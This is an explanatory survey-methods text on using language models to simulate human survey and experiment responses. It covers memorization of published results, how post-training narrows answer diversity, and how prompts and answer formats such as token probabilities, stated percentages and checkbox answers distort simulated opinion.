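A model trained on text about a study can reproduce the study's result without simulating anyone. Suppose a published experiment found that a message raised support for a vaccine by 5 points. A model that has memorized this result could shift its answers by about 5 points when given the message. The simulation would look very accurate, but that would be no reason to trust the model's prediction for a new message.

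One safeguard is to use answers that people gave after the model's training data ended. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (August 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 made its predictions before anyone had filled in the questionnaires, so the answers could not have been in its training data. But a late date is not always enough, because opinion on a familiar question may have hardly changed since the last poll in the training data. Conversely, the model may fail on a question about a very recent event because its training data does not cover the event, just as a person who had missed the news would fail.

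Researchers can also alter the materials, for example by changing the amounts in a gamble or the setting of an experiment, so that the published answer no longer applies. This is expensive because they then need new human answers to the altered version. Memorization would explain why Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed the default effect in a classic experiment but not in a new one, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

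A third method is to use unpublished studies. The best-known example is also one of the strongest results in favour of simulation. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments that had been run on representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, before adjustment for noise in the human results. For unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, the correlation was 0.90.

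If GPT-4 had mainly been remembering results, its predictions should have been much worse for the unpublished studies. The higher figure for those studies does not mean that the model is better at predicting new experiments, since the two sets of studies were different. The unpublished experiments may also have resembled published ones on the same subjects, but it is legitimate to predict a new case by learning from similar ones, and human experts do it too.

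*Nature* has since published an expanded version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations remained high for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, and when some prominent open-weight models made the predictions. They were lower for 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but still comparable to the combined forecasts of experts. The model systematically overestimated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, estimates that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones and notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

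One reason these results differ from Verasight's large errors on new questions is that errors common to both conditions of an experiment cancel out. Another may be that the prompt includes the experimental message. A model that has read a lot of persuasive writing can compare two messages even if it has never seen either, but a question about Venezuela contains no information about how closely people have been following the news.

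The *Nature* study covers answers to survey questions. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) covers behaviour in field experiments and reports 78% accuracy on 276 of them. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity or social norms, perhaps because such norms often go unwritten. All 276 experiments had been published, so the result is weaker evidence of simulation than the success with unpublished studies.

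When only published studies are available, researchers can at least test whether the model has memorized them. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) includes such a test for AI agents that reanalyse data. The agent receives a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and has to state the size of the effect. The researchers flag the study as possibly memorized if the answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. A model could come that close by luck, because many effects in social science are similar in size. It could also get the size wrong but have memorized the direction of the effect, which may be enough to improve a simulation.

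Other checks for memorisation are less direct. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini where to submit papers that *Science* had already published. The model never suggested *Science* unprompted, and it picked *Science* from a list of four journals only 12% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model can learn a paper's findings without learning where it was published. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* also found little evidence of memorisation in its simulated tests.

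Memory can also make progress between models look faster than it is. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows this with fifteen models that estimated the probabilities of events from an online prediction market. On the original set of questions, the leading models were 35.8% better than the small ones. Some of those events had happened before the newer models' training data ended, so the models may have read about the outcomes. On 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after every model's training data ended, the advantage fell to 8.9%. Similarly, a newer model could seem better at simulating voters only because it had read more recent polls.

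## What post-training changes

In pretraining, a model does best when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. If 60% of the people who comment on a tax support it and 40% oppose it, the best prediction gives the two views those same probabilities. In post-training, developers instead train the model to produce replies that raters prefer. A rater who compares two answers about the tax judges which one is more helpful or sensible, not how many people would have given it. A model that always gave the better-liked answer would do well in this training, but its answers would not show how people's views are divided. The GPT-3 that Argyle and colleagues used in 2022 was a base model, but most of the later results come from post-trained assistants.

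### How a reward changes a split

In the standard method of reward training, the model tries out answers and receives a reward r for each, which is its predicted rating. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Training maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β D(π‖π₀)

Here π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer x, and π(x) is the new probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, with natural logarithms, and β sets the price of drifting. The best solution is

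π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a starting model answers "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40%, exactly as people do. The reward for "agree" is higher by 0.5, and β is also 0.5. The weight on "agree" is then multiplied by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.72, which raises it from 0.6 to 1.63, while the weight on "disagree" stays at 0.4. Rescaled to sum to 100%, the split is about 80/20. With β at 0.25, it would be about 92/8.

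The same reward gap shifts answers much more when opinion is divided. It turns a 50/50 split into 73/27, but a 90/10 split into only 96/4. It can also reverse a majority. If raters had preferred "disagree" in the first example, that answer would have gone from 40% to 64%. If they had liked both answers equally, the split would have stayed at 60/40, so the formula predicts a distortion only where raters have a preference.

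Real training only approximates this ideal solution, and raters mostly judge ordinary chatbot replies rather than survey answers. The formula shows how training for approval can make a minority view rarer in a model's answers, but it does not give the size of the reward gap on any survey question.

### Predicting people's moves in games

The largest comparison of models before and after post-training used games. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, took 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. Both had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

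- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round (1,788 decisions).
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product, and the buyer decides whether to believe it, over 20 rounds (3,180 decisions).
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave for another partner (1,182 decisions).
- In repeated matrix games, people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they cooperate or betray, or of Battle of the Sexes, where they try to coordinate but prefer different outcomes (3,900 decisions).

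Shapira and colleagues gave the models the rules and the history of the game up to the decision, then read off the probabilities of the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They scored each pair as a win for the model whose probabilities correlated better with the human decisions.

| Test | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
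| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All four | 213 | 22 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The count for the four repeated games leaves out pairs in which either model often failed to produce a valid decision or both predicted very poorly. These exclusions make the margin look wider, but the base models still won 380 of 480 comparisons without them. The prompt format doesn't explain the margin either. Base models won about five times as often as post-trained ones, whether both received plain text or both received the chat format that only the post-trained model had learned. Telling the models to act selfishly, or to predict what a participant would do, made little difference.

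Even when a base model predicts a bargaining partner's decisions better, it may still predict them poorly. At least one of the two models reached a correlation of 0.5 with the human decisions in only four of the 480 comparisons.

In the last two rows of the table, the result is reversed, with post-trained models doing better on all 12 types of one-shot matrix game and on lotteries, where there is no opponent. The result also changed within bargaining games. Post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

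Shapira and colleagues explain this by the difference between what people approve of and what they do. Raters like fair and cooperative answers, but over several rounds people also bluff and retaliate, and a model trained on approval gives such behaviour too little probability. In a single round there is nothing to retaliate for, and people stay closer to textbook advice. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The correlation was 0.41 on average for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

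This account fits the pattern well, but nobody measured how raters would have scored these moves. One-shot matrix games are also standard textbook material, so post-training may just have made models better at recalling the textbook answer. Post-training improved prediction on two of the six tests, so it does not always make prediction worse.

### Opinion surveys before and after

In most of the evidence, post-trained models do not do better on surveys. They might be expected to, because a survey question, like a one-shot game, involves no history with an opponent.

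The first well-known results come from models that are now outdated. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. Without a persona, the base models' answers were closest to those of moderate people with lower incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The newest model, text-davinci-003, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. Its answers matched the typical liberal view but left out the liberals who disagreed, and it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. Prompting the models to answer as a particular group brought their answers only modestly closer to that group's.

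Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Each version answered zero-shot for 22 groups of Americans. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between each version's answers and the human answers.

| | Pew questions (OpinionQA) | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
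| Resampled human answers | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Base model | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Chat model | 0.308 | 0.383 |

The chat model's error was nearly twice the base model's, because it put most of its probability on a single answer letter, such as A. But the base model hardly beat a guess that gives every option the same share. After further training on survey answers, the two versions were almost equally accurate on the Pew questions, so post-training had not erased what the model had learned about opinion.

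These results are consistent with the lottery results, in which post-trained models did better, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose that 60% of people choose the gamble in some problems and 40% do in others. A model that gives the gamble a probability of 99% in the first kind and 1% in the second correlates perfectly with people's choices but is off by 39 percentage points in every problem. Post-training can improve a model's predictions of which answer is more popular while making its probabilities far too extreme.

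*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in newer models. Both tests used 59 Pew questions on economics and covered the views of the whole public and of six groups. In one test, the models answered in free text as individual participants, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other, the models stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The figures are average total variation distances, so lower is better. Giving every option an equal share scores 0.271.

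| | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models gave more realistic individual answers in every comparison, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the temperature of the post-trained models to 1.5 to make their answers more varied. Post-trained models were usually better at stating what percentage of people would give each answer. Claude Opus 4.6, whose base version is not public, had the lowest error on this task, 0.142. A post-trained model would therefore usually suit a pollster who wants one national figure, while a base model would suit a researcher who wants a thousand separate respondents.

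The differences between groups also grew, from about 70% of the human differences in the base models' individual answers to about twice the human differences in the post-trained models' answers. This fits other researchers' findings that assistants' answers stereotype groups and understate the variation within them.

SimBench supports the same division on a much wider range of questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests. Where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and it disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a 76/24 split. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models. With questions grouped by entropy, the correlation between human disagreement and the benefit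 of tuning was −0.94.

Hu and colleagues also estimated that less varied answers lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points, while the other effects of tuning, probably including better understanding of the task, raised them by 6.46. On this evidence, post-training helps overall but hurts on the questions that pollsters find most interesting. However, the researchers used the readout that suited each type of model, token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for tuned ones, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training.

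Training for approval may also explain some of SimBench's worst results. Even the best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer equal probability on questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracy theories, both of which an assistant learns to avoid. But they also failed to predict how funny people would find jokes. And GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above its overall score of 34.6, so post-training does not always stop a model from predicting unpopular attitudes.

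### Imitation narrows answers too

If rewards alone caused the loss of variety, a model that had only learned to imitate example answers should keep its variety. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with a simpler task than a survey. They told models to pick answers at random in given proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked 200 times for each of five sets of proportions.

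For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish every stage, the average total variation distance from the target grew at each step:

| Stage | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 0.411 |
| After rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

Almost half of the increase came before the second-to-last row, in a stage that used no preferences or rewards. In Mistral-7B, which its developer says was trained only by imitation, the distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. The reward formula therefore can't fully explain the increase.

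Jang and colleagues also showed that more training does not by itself cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning, and its distance was 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 0.540. In another experiment, they added different amounts of the weight changes from OLMo-2's imitation stage to the base model. The distance was 0.317 with the full change and 0.410 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that imitation training narrows the answers, because only the weights differed and the prompt stayed the same.

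Imitation could have this effect because a training example usually pairs a request with one good answer, not the range of answers people would give. The examples can also come from other assistants. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the examples for one version of Olmo 3 include text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model that imitates such text may pick up the effects of OpenAI's post-training in addition to those of its own.

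A model that chooses A or B at random looks like one that answers for a varied group of people, but the two are different. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same persona and the same Pew question 50 times, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the persona-question pairs, although each persona contained only six demographic facts.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models answer more like people on SimBench. Within a model family, each increase in size by the same factor added roughly the same number of points, so equal gains require ever larger increases in size. Instruction tuning could badly hurt small models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored −21.4 after tuning, worse than its base version, while the 32-billion version rose from 15.9 to 19.8. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning but only at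 0.48 with competition mathematics, which suggests that knowledge of the world matters more here than the ability to solve hard problems.

Larger models still showed the effect of post-training in games. Shapira and colleagues report that in bargaining, the base models' typical lead in correlation over their post-trained versions grew from 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. A larger assistant can therefore be better than a smaller one at stating public opinion, yet further behind its own base model at predicting what a bargaining partner will do.

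Newer and larger models also differ in how much their answers vary. *CogGym* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly at temperature 1 and compared the spread of their answers with the spread among people. GPT-5.2 had 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, the small open model Gemma 4 14%, and Claude Opus 10%. All of these models have been through post-training, so post-training need not cause a severe loss of variety. The ranking doesn't follow model size, which points to differences in how developers train their models. Even a model whose answers vary as much as people's may vary in ways that people don't.

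Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could help a model work out what a particular person would think, or it could lead the model to the answer that a careful person ought to give. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) raises both possibilities for business decisions, where people often depart from the optimal rule. In practice, reasoning has changed little:

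| Comparison on SimBench | Without, or with less, reasoning | With more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low and high effort | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1, told to think step by step | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, told to think step by step | 32.9 | 33.2 |

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between answering directly and reasoning step by step for GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3. In *OmniSimulator* (2026), the thinking mode of several Qwen3 models brought little or no consistent improvement in simulating users from their past behaviour. The written reasoning often consisted of justifications that would have fitted almost anyone.

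The results for newer models are similar. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared where models and people first click on a screen. Rank agreement with people was 0.30 for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 0.27 for the older GPT-4.1 without it. Since both the model and the reasoning changed, even this small gain may not come from reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions that followed, GPT-5.2 was further from people than GPT-4.1. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the reasoning effort directly, and no model covered real respondents as well as a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical baseline, at any setting.

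Reasoning can also make a simulation look more human than it is, as *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) found in negotiations between several simulated parties. With reasoning switched on, the talks took more varied paths but ended the same way. Someone who read a few transcripts would probably approve the simulation, but a planner couldn't use it to learn how often talks fail.

There are exceptions, such as the lottery choices from four cities, where the reasoning model o1-mini came closer to people's risk aversion than GPT-4o did. Overall, reasoning has not reliably made models closer to people or more uniform.

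### Reasons for doubt

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a base model as a mixture of the many people who wrote its text, and argues that researchers should simulate people with base models. This is hard because a base model continues a text and may not answer the question. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), base models gave many more invalid answers than tuned ones, and their valid answers varied so much that the paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) needed three worked examples in the prompt to get stable replies. Shapira and colleagues found that without a fixed answer format, the probability that base models assigned to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

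Base models' answers may also fail to reflect the persona. When Suh and colleagues named an education level in the prompt, the base Llama-2-7B's answers were not noticeably closer to those of people with that level than to anyone else's. The newer base models in *Emulate or Estimate?* did better. The differences between their simulated groups correlated with the differences between the human groups at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained versions. The groups in that study were mostly political and the questions economic, which is the easiest combination for persona prompting.

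Random answers can also be mistaken for human variety. If people split 60/40, a model that answers at random is off by 10 points, while one that always gives the popular answer is off by 40. A base model could therefore score better than an assistant without representing anyone's views. This probably explains much of the gap in Suh and colleagues' test, where the base model did about as well as guessing that every answer was equally common. The objection is weaker against Grief-Albert and colleagues' results. Their base models beat that guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons by total variation, but in 20 of 21 by Wasserstein distance. The models' wrong answers tended to be nearer the right ones on the scale than random answers would be.

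It is also hard to say which part of post-training is responsible, because companies do not publish what they train on. The opinions of OpenAI's early assistants resembled those of the raters described in one of its papers, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues still could not conclude that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data and raters behind its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its base models, so feedback does not always have this effect.

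The leading companies do not release the base versions of their best models either, so outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the assistants that pollsters and firms mostly use. They have to assume that smaller open models behave similarly. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names the lack of models released at each training stage as an obstacle to this research, with OLMo as a notable exception. Six of the 13 versions of Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* went from pretraining to reward training without first learning to imitate example answers. Surveying those six would help separate the effect of rewards from that of imitation.

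## How the prompt and the answer format distort the result

Researchers can't undo a commercial assistant's post-training, but they choose how to question it and record its answers. These choices can account for much of the measured difference from people. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) used two answer formats to ask five models an American survey question about recent life events. With the same models and personas, the error was 53% to 77% smaller when the simulated respondents gave a probability for every option instead of ticking the ones that applied.

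### Four readouts

Suppose a model answering as a 50-year-old nurse gives "agree" a probability of 0.7 as the next word and "disagree" 0.3. A researcher who reads the token probabilities records a 70/30 split. A researcher who samples answers at temperature zero records "agree" every time. If the model is asked what percentage of nurses that age would agree, it may write 55%. If it can reply freely, it may write "I see both sides, but on balance yes", and someone has to decide whether to count that as agreement or as a neutral answer.

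Token probabilities, stated percentages and free-text replies can give different results because they come from different tasks. Token probabilities describe how one reply is likely to begin. A stated percentage is text the model writes about a group, and it need not match the probabilities of the model's own answers. Free-text replies have to be coded, which adds the coder's judgement. Token probabilities can also mislead because researchers usually keep only the probabilities of the option letters and rescale them to add up to 1. If the model was likely to begin its reply with some other word, the rescaled figures describe answers it would seldom have given.

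### Percentages that contradict the answers

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) measured how often two of these readouts give different top answers. Three open-weight models answered World Values Survey questions as typical respondents from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest token probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage.

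Stated percentages and token probabilities also differed in spread. The normalised entropy of human answers averaged 0.77, where 1 is an even split. The stated percentages were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51. Both methods were about equally good at picking the most common human answer, so the stated percentages were closer to the human distributions overall almost entirely because of their spread.

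Mixing the two readouts is the solution that Liu and colleagues propose:

D = w · D_token + (1 − w) · D_stated

A training procedure chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, so that the mixture stays close to the stated percentages but usually has the same top answer as the token probabilities. Suppose "agree" has a token probability of 90% but a stated percentage of 40%. With w at 0.25, the mixture gives it 52.5%, which makes it the top answer. If 45% of people agree, the stated percentage is off by 5 points and the mixture by 7.5.

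The real results show the same trade-off. Across six models and three sets of survey data, mixing raised the share of questions with matching top answers from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the average total variation distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The method therefore makes the reported distribution more consistent with what the model would answer and somewhat less like what people answered. That could suit someone studying how a model will behave as a simulated citizen, but a pollster who only wants the human percentages would do better to use the model's stated percentages without mixing.

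### Letters, order and flat answers

A flat distribution can match a country's answers by coincidence. When OLMo-3.1-32B stated percentages with no country in the prompt, Mongolia ranked second among the 66 countries and regions in similarity to the model's answers, although the model has seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so they resemble any fairly even guess.

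Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, had found this trap in older models. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from a US census survey, without personas, and read the token probabilities. The answers depended heavily on the letters that labelled the options. To measure this, the researchers shuffled the k options of each question and calculated

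A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

On a question with k options, a model with no preference for a letter picks A in 1/k of cases, so its A-bias is 0. If a model picks A 80% of the time on a question with two options, whatever A stands for, its A-bias is 0.3. If option A is "male", the model would seem to represent a population that is 80% male, and if the options were swapped, one that is 80% female.

All the models had a substantial bias towards the option labelled A, and it was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. People also tend to favour the first option on a list, but the models favoured A even when it was not first.

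Averaging over every possible order removes the bias, but the remaining answers may contain no information about public opinion. The model in the example ends up at 50/50 because its answer doesn't depend on the question, so the split is not a sign that the public is divided. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to even on all kinds of questions, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people say no. Such a model seems to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these results may not hold for newer ones, and even then the answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question. Shuffling the options is still an easy precaution, but an even split afterwards is not in itself evidence of divided opinion.

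### Ticking boxes

Many surveys ask people to tick everything that applies. Doudkin took six such questions from American, British and German surveys and had language models answer them as samples of up to 500 personas, each described by four demographic facts. In one request the model ticked options as that person, and in a separate request it gave each option a probability from 0 to 100. The questions had 60 options in total, and Doudkin tested each question on three to five models, for 206 combinations of option and model.

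In 85 of the 206 combinations, no simulated respondent ticked the option, and in another 15, all of them did. Neither happened when the personas gave probabilities. Some of the options that no simulated respondent ticked were common among real people. About 22% of real Americans reported a visit to an emergency room, but with two of the five models, no simulated respondent did. On a German question about the most important issues, 23% of people named immigration, but with two of three models, no simulated respondent did.

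Asking the model to tick an option reduces a probability to yes or no. If the model gives almost every persona about a 20% chance of an emergency-room visit, "no" is the best guess for each, and a sample of 500 contains almost no visits. Likewise, an option that is fairly likely for everyone ends up at 100%. For the most popular third of options, probabilities were about 17 points more accurate than ticks, but for the rarest third, ticks were about 4 points more accurate, because never choosing an option with a true share of 3% gives an error of only 3 points.

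Probabilities can also add up to more than the question allows. The German survey allowed two answers, so people's choices added up to 192%, but the average probabilities from two of the models added up to 620% and 760%. These probabilities were much less accurate than ticks until Doudkin scaled them down to total 200%.

The persona instruction told the model to give answers that would be "typical and plausible" for such a person, which could have caused the missing answers. Doudkin therefore changed the instruction and repeated the life-events question with Claude Haiku 4.5.

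| Instruction | Options nobody ticked, of 13 | Average error, ticks | Average error, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as is typical and plausible | 8 | 9.4 points | 4.6 points |
| The same without that phrase | 8 | 9.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Answer as one randomly drawn person | 8 | 7.8 points | 4.6 points |

The wording changed the size of the error but did not bring back the missing options. Matching the temperature of the two formats made little difference. Longer personas helped more. In a test on 30 demographic groups, Claude Haiku 4.5 first wrote a short life story from the same four facts and then answered from it. The average error fell from 11.4 to 9.6 points when the model ticked answers and from 6.1 to 4.5 when it gave probabilities. The story added no information about anyone, so the improvement came purely from presentation. Using the national figures for every group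 would have given an error of 4.9 points.

Doudkin also asked the models directly, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. On the three questions where the simulated and real populations matched properly, the average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 when personas ticked boxes and 5.3 when they gave probabilities that were then scaled. Using hundreds of personas was therefore at best slightly more accurate than asking directly. The probabilities also contained little information about individuals. When Doudkin shuffled them among the personas, the combinations of answers remained about as realistic, and on one question became more realistic. Doudkin's company, Minds AI Labs, has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, which makes these unflattering results more credible.

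### Turning free text into ratings

Market researchers often ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product, from 1 to 5. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, argue that models do badly at this mainly because researchers ask them for a number. The team, from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, used 57 surveys on ideas for personal care products, answered by 9,300 Americans. People mostly answered 4 or 5, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given each person's demographics and the product description, mostly answered 3.

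Maier and colleagues instead let the model say in a sentence or two how likely it was to buy the product. A second program, an embedding model, turns the reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five anchor statements, one for each rating, such as "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for a 5. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the reply matches each anchor. Apart from a small optional adjustment, the probability of rating r is

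p(r) ∝ similarity(r) − lowest similarity

Suppose a reply's similarities to the five anchors are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.46. Subtracting the lowest gives 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16, and dividing each by their total gives 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%. Without the subtraction, the distribution would be nearly flat, at 15%, 17%, 20%, 25% and 23%. The researchers repeat this with six sets of anchors and average the results.

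With GPT-4o, the largest gap between the human and simulated cumulative shares fell from 74 points for direct ratings to 12. The headline result, about 90% of human reliability, concerns the ranking of the products. Maier and colleagues correlated the products' average ratings from people with those from the model, then divided by the correlation between two halves of the human sample:

90% ≈ correlation(people, model) / correlation(people, other people)

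If the two halves correlated at 0.7, for example, the model's correlation would be 0.63, or 90% of that. Direct ratings had already reached about 80% on this measure, so the method improved the shape of the distribution much more than the ranking.

The human answers were only statements of intent about hypothetical products, so the figure does not mean that the model predicted purchases with 90% accuracy.

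The better-shaped distribution is also weaker evidence of realistic consumers than it seems. In the example, a single reply produced a spread over four ratings, so a thousand identical replies would still look like a varied public. When the researchers left all demographic facts out of the prompt for Gemini, it produced the most realistic distribution, with the largest gap shrinking to 9 points. But it also became much worse at telling good products from bad ones, and its ranking score fell from 92% to 50%.

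Maier and colleagues wrote and adjusted the anchors by hand using the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on other surveys. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) tried this kind of mapping on 69 test replies, and the share that received exactly the expected rating ranged from 33% to 90% depending on the subject. This is weak evidence because one researcher decided what the right ratings were.

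### A price that changes everything else

The question can distort the result as much as the way the answer is read out. In an experiment on people, the researcher can change only a price, because the participants already have incomes, habits and a local shop. A simulated customer has only the details in the prompt, and Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that the model fills in the missing circumstances differently when the price changes.

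One study tested GPT-4o mini on 40 grocery products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular one. At higher prices, the model also gave higher estimates of what the customer had paid last time, what a rival brand cost and how long the product had before it expired. These estimates are reasonable, since such things go together in real shops, but they mean the experiment no longer changes only the price and so can't isolate the effect of price.

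Suppose a customer has a 50% chance of buying a pack of cola when it costs the same as the rival brand, and the chance rises by 10 points for every dollar the cola is cheaper and falls by 10 points for every dollar it is more expensive. The rival costs $8, but the model guesses the rival's price from the cola's. It also assumes that a $6 pack is old stock, which lowers the chance by 20 points.

| Price of the cola | Chance of buying, rival at $8 | Rival price the model assumes | Simulated chance of buying |
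|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 70% | $6 | 30% |
| $8 | 50% | $8 | 50% |
| $10 | 30% | $9 | 40% |

Gui and Toubia found that among 991 Americans, willingness to buy fell as the price rose, but in the model's answers it rose and then fell, even when the researchers excluded a price of zero. A shop that trusted the simulation would think that discounting an already low price loses customers.

The researcher wants the chance of buying when someone sets the price, written P(buy | do(price)) in causal inference. The model may instead give the chance of buying in situations where that price happens to occur, P(buy | price). A prompt that only states the price can be read as either question. Gui and Toubia point out that a better model can't solve this, because any answer that is right for one question is wrong for the other.

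Stating more of the circumstances helps only up to a point. In a separate test with personas, the average error in the predicted chance of buying was 22.5 points with 14 demographic facts. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money reduced it to 9.7 points, but adding 15 more traits, such as numeracy and personality, raised it again to 19.3. Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. When they stated the rival's price in a prompt about Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and always refused if it cost more, whereas real shoppers would not all respond the same way.

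Their remedy is to explain the experiment in the prompt, telling the model that the price is drawn at random from a certain range and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 53 to 40 points, and the improvement across OpenAI models ranged from 1% to over 60%. With an error of 40 points, the predictions are still useless for setting a price. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the gain may come from that change, since models in the Montreal travel study also predicted better as experts than as the student.

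Independent evidence partly supports the remedy. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, also got a demand curve shaped like an upside-down U from GPT-4o, which read a price of zero as an error. Spelling out the experiment restored a downward slope. In two more complicated games, where players have to work out what others know or will do, the prompt also had to guide the model's reasoning. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises the concern that a model that knows about the experiment may no longer be simulating the decision an ordinary shopper makes. This matters for a psychologist studying how people decide, but hardly for a sales forecast.

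### Hundreds of defensible set-ups

A researcher has to settle all of these details, and there is rarely an agreed right choice. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) counted 252 set-ups from nine models and a few settings for each of three other decisions: the temperature or reasoning effort, how many demographic facts to include, and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Including four readouts would make 1,008.

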